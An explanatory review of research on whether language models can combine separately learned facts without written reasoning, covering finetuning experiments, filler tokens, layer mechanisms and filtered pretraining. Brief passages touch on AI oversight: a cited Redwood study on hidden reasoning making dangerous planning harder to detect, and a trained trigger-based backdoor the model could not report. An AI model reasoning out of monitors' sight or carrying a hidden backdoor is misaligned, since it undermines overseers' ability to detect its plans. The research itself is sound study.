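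For each triplet, the researchers wrote two questions about single facts ("Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Hay born?") and one two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"). They wrote two answers to the two-hop question, one that named Hay before giving the city and one that gave only the city. They phrased each of the four resulting question-and-answer pairs in 30 ways so that the model would learn the fact rather than a particular wording.

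The training data included all four pairs for 450 of the triplets. These showed the model how to do the task, including how to answer without naming the spouse. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts. The complete set had 68,580 questions and answers. The test consisted of two-hop questions about these 243 triplets, whose facts the model had learned but never seen combined.

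Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was at chance. The right town had not even become more likely in the two open models, which gave the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled between the questions.

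One possible cause is that the model stored the facts in the wrong layers. To answer in one forward pass, the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. This could not be the whole problem, because if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces. The accuracy of direct answers stayed close to chance.

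They then added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in the tenth of its 32 layers whenever it saw a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Two changes to the experiment allowed Llama 3 8B to answer some of the questions directly. In one, the researchers always put the two facts about a triplet in the same training document. In the other, they skipped the finetuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other triplets.

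The first result may not involve much reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn to link them directly. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can use them together without retrieving either from its weights.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found no such benefit from training on the two facts side by side. They invented people with names such as ReverentDawn and gave each a birth year between 1991 and 2010. They then finetuned models, mainly Llama 2 13B, on one person's birth year and on the fact that a second person was born in the same year. The model gave the second person's birth year correctly 5% of the time when it had learned the facts separately and 6% when it had learned them side by side. Guessing would also score 5%.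 With the facts in its prompt, the model scored 100%. On five similar tasks, such as working out who was older, finetuned models stayed within three percentage points of chance, while models with the facts in the prompt scored between 85% and 100%.

The order of the facts may explain why the two studies disagree. Balesni and colleagues always put Russ before Showing, which suits a model that predicts forwards. If Hu and colleagues' training text followed the order in which they list the facts, the year came before the second person's name, and the reversal curse would keep the model from learning to produce the year from the name. Most of their other tasks have yes-or-no answers, so the model had nothing to associate. If this is right, putting the facts in the same document helps mainly by creating a shortcut.

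In both studies, models combined facts more easily when they were in the prompt than when they were learned separately by finetuning. In the hidden-city task, finetuning worked better than the prompt. That task needed hundreds of lines, while a two-hop question needs only two, which the model can find by matching names. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two methods directly by giving models the same facts in the prompt and through finetuning.

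### One invented fact and one real one

Models can make some use of finetuned facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts linking an invented person to something real, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked who created that person's favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine the new fact with one from its pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala.

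Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. No document could have linked an invented person to Odersky, so these answers are good evidence that a model can combine two separately learned facts inside a forward pass.

The 20% includes some lucky guesses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test with 18 sets of facts. Llama 3 8B scored 8% before learning any of the invented facts and 17% afterwards, so nearly half of its correct answers may have been guesses. Many of the questions have fairly few plausible answers, such as famous cities.

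Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference. They suggested that models represent facts learned in pretraining differently from those learned in finetuning, but noted that this did not explain why models could combine one fact of each kind.

### Facts that models already know

Tests on real facts avoid finetuning, but the answer may have appeared in the model's training data, as with the Taylor Swift question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could connect the two without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose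 starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

A test set from January 2026 guards against such shortcuts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few documents are likely to connect the two facts. Each type of question also has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score under 5%. The test excludes steps that are too easy, such as identifying the 17th US president, because the phrase "17th US president" so often appears beside Andrew Johnson's name.

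The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) followed the question in the prompt.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

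Filler tokens contain no information about the question, but the model does some processing at every position in the text, and the processing at the last position can use results from earlier ones. A few hundred extra positions therefore let the model do more work in parallel, although the number of layers stays the same. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as counting did.

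The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. To work around this, the person who ran the test wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it and marked the answer wrong if the service returned any reasoning. The model might still have reasoned in some cases without the service returning the text, and the tester estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions suggests it hadn't, since hidden written reasoning should have made those easy too. Answers also had a limit of 20 tokens, which left little space for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference.

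On a related set of questions, two models were much better at adding two recalled facts than at using the sum to look up a third. When asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89%. When asked which element has an atomic number equal to the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 36%. A model can recall two numbers in parallel and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the total, so the third lookup has to happen late in the forward pass, when few layers remain.

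When the prompt supplied tables of all the relevant facts, and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. It could follow a chain of facts in a single pass if it didn't have to recall each one from its weights.

The choice of questions has a large effect on the results. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MQuAKE, an older collection of questions about real people, places and works. Llama 3 8B had learned both of the separate facts for 1,029 of the two-hop questions, and it answered 609 of those (59%) correctly. GPT-4, a much more capable model, scored under 10% on the January test. MQuAKE's chains mostly link things that people write about together, such as an author and the author's country, which probably makes the answers easier to guess or remember. On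 longer chains, Liu and colleagues could sometimes detect the final answer at an earlier layer of the model than the bridge entity, which suggests that the model does not always work through the links in order.

These figures partly resolve the apparent conflict between the results for finetuned and released models. When the questions ruled out easy shortcuts, GPT-4 was nearly as bad at combining real facts as finetuned models were at combining invented ones. The high scores come mainly from newer models.

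### More recent models

Models have continued to improve at working without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Many improved with filler, especially Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models, though GLM-5 showed no significant gain. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without filler and 100% with it. In earlier research described by Balesni and colleagues, models learned to use filler only with difficulty and with specially prepared training data. The new results show how much some models can now compute before they produce a visible word, but arithmetic does not test whether a model can use one fact to retrieve another.

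The newest evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, which finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. Its main examples are problems on which Sol did badly, and Astra was good at some of them, fair at others and bad at the rest. Because the author selected these problems, the results don't give a general success rate to compare with Gemini's 60%, but they suggest that the January figures are already out of date.

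According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, dangerous planning becomes harder to detect if models can do extensive reasoning without writing it down. The study extends the measurements to 43 benchmarks and compares models with people using each model's time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

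### Why the second step fails

Two studies from 2026 help explain why finetuned facts are so hard to combine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own and 273,600 two-hop chains, each combining two facts. The chains used only 95% of the facts.

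After long training, the models answered new chains perfectly if both facts came from the 95%. Later they also got better at chains in which only the first fact came from the 5%. They never learned to answer chains in which the second fact came from the 5%, even though they could recall that fact correctly on its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to what the different layers do. When a model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this only if the model was trained to use that fact as a second step, because training on the fact alone teaches them only to output the answer.

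This fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. Their models had been trained on two-hop questions, but never on ones involving the birthplaces in the test, so those birthplaces were like the 5%. In the Scala example, only the first fact was new. The model had learned the second in pretraining, where it had probably seen many indirect descriptions of Scala and had some practice getting from those to facts about it. This comparison is only suggestive, because it is between tiny models and large ones.

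If the explanation is right, a model that could use its lower layers twice should do better. Zhang and colleagues built one by running the same layers twice, which standard language models do not do. On chains whose second fact had never appeared in a chain, accuracy rose from near zero to 97% if the first fact had appeared in one and 84% if it had not. With real facts in ordinary language, the scores were 79% and 66%.

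### Storing a fact so that the model can use it

A familiar second fact is evidently not enough, since Llama 3 8B still failed about four-fifths of the questions about people like Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. Shi proposes that finetuning teaches the model to output a word, while the second step needs an internal representation of what the word refers to. Balesni and colleagues had suspected such a mismatch.

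Shi's main tests replace real facts with false ones. In one, finetuning taught a model that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya was a citizen of Latvia. Asked for the official language of the country where Lipnitskaya held citizenship, the model repeated the country's name, "Latvia". In another, it learned that gelato came from Portugal. Asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin, it answered "Rome", apparently still treating Italy as the country of origin.

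Measurements inside the model support this account. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Shi took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" and compared it with the original model's hidden states for the new country and the old one. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase's hidden state was closer to that of the new entity in 23% of questions before finetuning and in only 38% afterwards. The finetuned model could state the new fact almost every time, but the representation it passed to the second step was still usually closer to the old entity.

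Shi then replaced that hidden state with the original model's representation of the new country and changed nothing else. On one form of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% across versions of Qwen2.5-7B finetuned in different ways. This is stronger evidence than the distances because it shows that the second step worked when given the right representation.

The repair, which Shi calls Legible, builds this into the finetuning. Ordinary finetuning minimises a loss, *L*_LM, that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Shi adds a term with two parts:

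*L* = *L*_LM + *w*(*L*_read + *L*_keep)

*L*_read is the squared distance between two hidden states, divided by the squared length of the second. The first is the model's hidden state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The second is the original model's hidden state for "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". Minimising *L*_read gives the later layers similar inputs for the phrase and the name. *L*_keep uses the same kind of distance to penalise changes in the model's representations of three other people's countries. The weight *w* is 3. The training text contains no two-hop questions.

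Shi tested this on 213 questions where the model had learned a new first fact and already knew the second. The table gives the share of correct answers. Its first column shows how often each original model could combine the true facts.

| Model | True facts, before finetuning | New facts, ordinary finetuning | New facts, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
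| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

CaKE, an earlier method that adds reasoning exercises written by another language model, did not have this effect. It scored 0.27 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below ordinary finetuning.

The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in a short output, for either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.15 with ordinary finetuning and 0.50 with Shi's method. The improvement therefore holds under both rules, but the absolute scores depend on the rule. On the test with invented people and real entities, the method raised Llama 3 8B from 17% to 49%. The model could reasonably have scored at most 67%, its accuracy when the question named the real entity.

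Shi's method also damaged other knowledge. Changing one person's citizenship should not affect anyone else's, but after the method changed one fact, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the right answer for only 66% of the facts of the same type that it had known about other subjects. Ordinary finetuning did worse, at 42%.

The same problem seems to occur in a milder form with facts learned in pretraining. Shi used the method to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, without adding any information. On questions where the model knew both facts separately, its accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary finetuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%.

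All of these tests use a bridge entity that the model already knew, such as a real country. The method needs the original model's representation of that entity as its target, and the original model has no useful representation of an invented person like Hay. So Shi's results explain why a new fact combines poorly with an old one and show how to improve this. They do not show that the method would work for Balesni and colleagues' fully invented triplets.

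### The effect of written reasoning

Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty once the model can recall the facts. Balesni and colleagues' finetuned models answered the same two-hop questions well when they could write the spouse's name first, with no change to their weights. On the January test, Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, which scored 31% on the two-hop questions.

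The earlier findings make it fairly clear why writing out the intermediate answer helps. Once a model has written "Hay", it only has to find where Hay was born in the next forward pass. This lets the model use its lower layers a second time, much as Zhang and colleagues' loop does. It also avoids the mismatch that Shi found, because this method needs a word to output.

Writing out facts does not help if the model can't recall them. Hu and colleagues trained their model to state the relevant facts before it answered. This improved its accuracy when it had to recall two people's birth years and compare them, but accuracy stayed at chance when it first had to recall who shared a birth year with the person in the question. The reversal curse is a likely cause here too. If the training text mostly named the other person first, the model would have had to recall the relation backwards.

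Recall also depends on how developers arrange their training data. To save computing time, they usually pack several documents into each training sequence. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether packing affects later reasoning. They trained models on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require more than one article. The models then had to answer the questions without access to the articles. They first wrote out the articles they remembered, so the experiment did not test whether they could combine facts without written reasoning.

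Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.7% of the questions correctly when each training sequence contained one article, and 67.5% when each contained six. Part of the gain came from better recall. The share of articles it chose correctly rose from 66% to 72%, and the share whose content it recalled incorrectly fell from 31% to 25%. Packing ten articles into each sequence helped less, and the share recalled incorrectly was then 44%.

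The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from attending to one article while processing another, so putting related articles side by side was not enough. The benefit also depended on changing the groups. Gemma 2 2B scored 58.6% with no packing and 63.7% when the researchers formed new pairs for each pass through the data, but only 57.0% when the pairs and their order stayed the same. A model that always sees an article next to the same text may come to depend on that text to recall the article.

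The researchers formed the groups from the benchmark's lists, which give each question's relevant articles and some misleading ones. Developers of general-purpose models don't know which documents a future question will require, so random packing may help them less.

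## Theory and internal measurements of how scattered facts are joined

Finetuned models can identify a city from thousands of distances but often can't combine two plainly stated facts. Researchers have investigated why in two ways. Some prove theorems about simplified versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, but real models may behave differently. Others measure or alter what happens inside real models, which requires access to the weights. The models they have studied are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

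### True and false conclusions from the same training

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single process produces both sound inferences and false beliefs. Suppose a model's finetuning data mention several people who live in Paris and speak French, and also state that Raul lives in Paris. The model infers that Raul speaks French. If the data describe the other people as Java programmers instead of French speakers, the model infers that Raul programs in Java, although living in Paris is no reason to think so.

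To test this, the researchers invented 100 people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as a city, and an implication, such as a language. The finetuning data gave both for four people in each group and only the fact for the other 16. They then tested whether the model could supply the missing implications.

The model ranked ten candidates, the five facts and five implications, by probability. A rank of 0 means it put the correct candidate first. A model that had learned only what kind of answer to give, such as a language, would have an average rank of 2. The table shows the average ranks.

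| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

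All five models were almost perfect when the link was real. For the four kinds of arbitrary link, 17 of the 20 results were better than 2, some only slightly. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and reported the one with the best test result. The table therefore shows what finetuning can achieve, and typical results may be worse.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used 500 real people and randomly paired their birthplaces with sports. There were ten sports, so random guessing would give an average rank of 4.5. The five models' average ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's results varied greatly between runs.

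Huang and colleagues call the false conclusions hallucinations. The term is a little harsh, because the arbitrary links held for every example in the training data, and the answer key was written as if they held for everyone else. The mistake is to treat four people as enough evidence for a link with no other support.

### Why a few examples can be enough

To explain this efficiency, the researchers studied a one-layer transformer that uses only attention, the operation that gathers information from earlier tokens. Its answers depend mainly on two matrices, or grids of numbers. The value matrix turns a name into an internal code, and the output matrix turns that code into scores for the possible answers.

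Theorists often multiply the two matrices into one, which doesn't change what the model can compute but does change what it learns. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 names in 20 groups of four, with the implication given for only one name in each group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices gave the right implications for the other 60 names.

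A combined matrix has a separate entry for every pairing of a name with an answer. No training example covers Raul's language, so nothing makes French more likely for him than Japanese. With separate matrices, the model must give Raul a code that leads to Paris. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, training has already produced a code that leads to both. The simplest solution is to give Raul a similar code, which also leads to French.

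Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards those with small weights. For a combined matrix, this keeps the sum of its squared entries small. For separate matrices, it keeps the squared entries of both small, which is equivalent to giving their product a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. It is lower when the columns share a pattern.

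A simplified example with two people shows the difference. Each number measures how strongly a name leads the model to favour an answer over the alternatives. Training has set three of the numbers to 1, and *x* is the one it never tested.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | *x* |

The sum of the squared entries is 3 + *x*², which is smallest when *x* is 0. A model with a combined matrix therefore learns nothing about Raul's language. For *x* between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(*x*² − 2*x* + 5). It falls from about 2.24 at *x* = 0 to 2 at *x* = 1, then rises. With separate matrices, *x* therefore becomes 1, and the model predicts that Raul speaks French with the same confidence as it does for Alice. The numbers are the same if the second row is "Programs in Java", so the model predicts with equal confidence that Raul programs in Java.

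If the training data includes the implication for *a* people and omits it for *b* people, the same calculation gives *x* = √(*a*/*b*), up to a maximum of 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right implication leads every wrong answer by at least *x*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 16, as in their experiment on real models, this minimum lead is half of what training guarantees for the examples it covers. With one person in 100, it is about 0.1. The minimum lead depends on the ratio of *a* to *b* and not on the total number of examples, which would explain why so few are enough.

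Raul's code leads the small model directly to both Raul's city and its language, so this is not two-hop reasoning, in which the model would first find the city and then look up the language. That may be why Huang and colleagues got good results and Balesni and colleagues, who used invented married couples, got none. Many people in Huang's data share a city and a language, but Russ is probably the only person married to Hay, so there is nobody whose code Russ could share.

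The proof assumes that the model's attention is fixed and that groups are equal in size, and it describes only where training ends up if it continues indefinitely. When attention can also change, the researchers prove only that the combined matrix fails.

A model can also give false answers about facts it has stored. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyses a slightly fuller model that stores facts in pretraining and then learns a question format in finetuning. The finetuning doesn't need to repeat every fact, but it has to cover enough of the forms in which pretraining presented them. Otherwise the model can't access some of the facts and answers questions about them wrongly.

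### Finetuning as one added direction

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning often amounts to adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's hidden states in one constant direction. They studied Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks from earlier research, including the hidden functions and cities of *Connecting the Dots*.

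They finetuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their main experiments, the add-on sat in a single layer. They then recorded what it contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. The contributions nearly all lay along the same line, so the add-on did much the same thing whatever the text was about.

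To check that this direction mattered, Wang and colleagues extracted it and added it to the original model. The model could then often identify the function 3*x* + 2, though less reliably than after finetuning. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these worked as well as LoRA or better on the gambling, function and city tasks.

The explanation fits the gambling task best. Some models learned to play safe instead of gambling. In one of them, the words closest to the learned direction included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with the apparently unrelated "clarinet". If finetuning strengthens a general concept of caution, that would explain why the model both acts cautiously and calls itself cautious.

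For functions and cities, the researchers added the trained vector (the "constant direction") only where the code name appeared, so it worked more like a definition of that name than a change in the model's general behaviour. The results for cities were also weaker, and with Tokyo as the hidden city, the method had some success only in a few middle layers. Ordinary LoRA on all layers failed on both functions and cities, probably because the model overfitted the training examples.

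The directions for cities and functions are also hard to interpret. The one for Tokyo was not close to any meaningful words. The trained vectors for functions looked very different from an obvious candidate, the model's hidden state for the real name minus its hidden state for the code name. Repeated training runs also gave different vectors. Apparently many directions can have the same effect, so someone searching for a single "Tokyo direction" could miss what finetuning has added.

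In the last task, the model had to learn a backdoor, gambling when a trigger appeared in the prompt and playing safe otherwise. A steering vector did this almost perfectly on new examples, even though a constant push seems unable to produce conditional behaviour. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that it picks up the trigger. The model could not report that it had a backdoor with either the vector or LoRA, so this task doesn't show how a model might learn to describe such behaviour.

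Wang and colleagues did not test the other three tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. Mixture of Functions would be a particularly useful test because it has no code name to add a vector to.

They propose that the original model already represents the hidden concept and uses it for many purposes, so finetuning only has to find a direction that activates it. If so, the thousands of distances only have to pick out Tokyo from the places the model already knows, after which it can answer questions about Tokyo's food.

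### Structures formed in pretraining

A new fact is useful only if other parts of the model can retrieve and use it. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes three groups of components involved in this process. Suppose a model learns from finetuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone asks what language people speak in John Doe's city. Upstream components detect John Doe in the question. Informative components, whose weights finetuning has changed, supply Tokyo. Downstream components, already shaped by pretraining, map Tokyo to Japanese.

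The new fact can also come second. A model that learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo can combine this with its knowledge that the Sensoji temple is in Tokyo to name the mayor of the temple's city. Feng and colleagues located the components for both kinds of question in OLMo 7B, which has 32 layers. They then repeated the finetuning with some layers held fixed. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop questions, where 0 is again the best.

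| Layers that could not change | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

When a model joins two facts, a fact stored in the earlier layers works as the first step, and one stored in the last layers works as the second. Whenever training could change some of the layers, the model still recalled the new fact itself perfectly. This is good evidence that a model can know a fact but be unable to use it because of where it is stored. Ordinary finetuning stores a copy in both places, which helps because nothing during training indicates which step the fact will later be needed for.

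Feng and colleagues suggest that downstream components form when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. The model could memorise the implication separately, or it could learn to derive it from the stored fact, a skill that would then work for new facts. If so, the order of the training data should matter.

The researchers tested this with made-up verbs. They assigned an animal to each city at random, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Some copies of the model learned all the "dax" facts before the "wug" implications, some in the opposite order, and some mixed together. All the copies then learned "dax" facts about new people. Those that had seen the implications first were much worse at working out the new people's animals, though they had learned the original facts and implications just as well.

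The researchers also tried to transfer the skill between models. They took the weight changes from one model's learning of the implications and added them to a second model, which had learned different "dax" facts about the same people. The average rank of the animals that followed from the second model's facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from a model that had learned the implications without the facts improved it only to 8.38. The transferred changes must therefore have contained a way to get from a city to its animal. They also contained some direct links between people and animals, since the second model became better at giving the first model's answers too.

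The effect of order also appeared in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. Huang and colleagues' theorem cannot explain this effect, because it describes only the end of training on a fixed set of examples. The models that saw the implications first still generalised a little, so Feng and colleagues' account is also incomplete. They note that the results depended on the learning rate and that some other mechanism must contribute.

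### Stages of learning in small transformers

Researchers can't easily watch these structures form as a large model is pretrained, so some train small models from scratch. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers learn to combine stored facts reliably only if training continues long after they have fitted their training data.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, followed the process in more detail with an eight-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained it on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of them. It went through three stages:

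1. It memorised the facts and the training questions but could not answer new questions.
2. It learned to answer new questions if both facts had already appeared in other two-hop questions.
3. It learned to answer questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own.

The model never learned to use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question if it had seen that fact only on its own. Zhang and colleagues later found the same failure. The more often a fact had served as the second step in training, the sooner the model could use it. Reaching the second stage did not require learning the facts separately, since a model trained only on two-hop questions also reached it, but later.

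The researchers moved hidden states between questions to find where the model represented the bridge entity. An everyday equivalent would be taking the hidden state that should represent Hay from a question about where Russ's spouse was born and putting it into a question about who employs Ann's teacher. If the model then named Hay's employer, the hidden state must have represented Hay in a form the model could use for a different second step. The transfer worked mainly in the middle layers.

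In the first stage, when the model could not yet answer new questions, the researchers could already identify the bridge entity from the hidden state at that point in the network 92% of the time. Finding "Hay" inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model can reason about Hay. Consistency was a better sign of that ability. In the second stage, the hidden states for the same entity became similar across different questions. In the third, the hidden states from facts seen only on their own moved towards the same cluster.

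Ye and colleagues conclude that such clusters are necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also learn what to do with them. The mix of data also mattered. The model reached the third stage when 80% of the facts appeared in two-hop questions, but not when 50% or 30% did. The team describes the results as preliminary guidance for large models, which have far richer knowledge and probably combine it differently.

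Brief finetuning may bring a new fact only as far as the first of these stages, which could explain why Shi's finetuned models could state a new fact but often failed to reason from it.

### Learning along concepts a model already has

If finetuning mostly activates concepts formed in pretraining, a model should join scattered facts most easily when they fit a grouping it already represents clearly. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this prediction on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

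They started from a relation in the models' pretraining data, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer a random label. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then finetuned the models on sentences about a fictional novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The sentences did not mention continents or explain the rule. They tested whether the models would also give a crab to Munich, which was not in the finetuning data. They repeated this with 70 relations.

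Before the finetuning, the researchers measured how clearly each model represented the original relation. They used a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in a hidden state by fixed weights and adds the results to predict an answer. If a probe can predict from the hidden state for "Munich" that the city is in Europe, the continent is linearly readable.

Within each model, how readable a relation was correlated with how well its labels carried over to new cases, at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation with readability remained strong, at 0.70 to 0.82, after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how common the names were in pretraining text.

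The probe also predicted some of the mistakes, though most remain unexplained. When a finetuned model gave Munich a zebra, it had in effect placed Munich in Asia. The probe's three highest-ranked answers matched 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors at random. The original model's top three answers matched 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

The correlations are high partly because the probe and the finetuned model had almost the same task. Both learned from the same places, grouped in the same way, and then had to sort new places into those groups. The result suggests that finetuning acts much like a simple classifier applied to what the model already represents. The label can be arbitrary, as Java was for Raul, as long as the grouping behind it is familiar. The evidence is correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not vary how readable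 a relation was and test whether generalisation changed too.

A more restrictive experiment also suggests that models can fit new items into concepts they already have. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained only the representations of new tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about order. After training on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, it had to infer that *a* < *c* without those statements in the prompt. It did better than chance on most tests, though not consistently. The trained representations had an organised structure, and Shaki and colleagues conclude that most of the reasoning happened during training, before the model was asked any questions.

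## Models trained with a subject or period left out

Almost every inference described so far relied on knowledge from pretraining. For example, GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from a set of distances because it had already learned where Paris is. Some researchers have pretrained models from scratch on text that leaves out a subject, or everything written after a certain date. Of the models studied, they come closest to a restricted system, because the missing knowledge should never have entered their weights. They are also relevant to the concern raised in *Connecting the Dots* that a model could piece together a censored fact from hints the censor missed.

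### Removing documents about a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, after removing documents about a potentially dangerous area of biology. To find these documents, they had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9% of those in a smaller set used for the last stage of training. Their looser filter used a second program to check the flagged documents in the smaller set and keep those it classified as harmless, so it removed only 5% of that set.

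Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option test of the omitted subject. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model sees each option separately after the question, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

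These models did not rebuild the missing facts from the other 90% or so of the documents, at least not in a form the test could detect. Two features of the study weaken it as evidence that models cannot infer missing facts. The researchers deliberately removed too much, including harmless related biology that might have supported an inference. The test also did not let the models write out their reasoning. Models of this size often fail to combine two facts in a single forward pass, so the remaining text could have implied an answer that the models could not reach.

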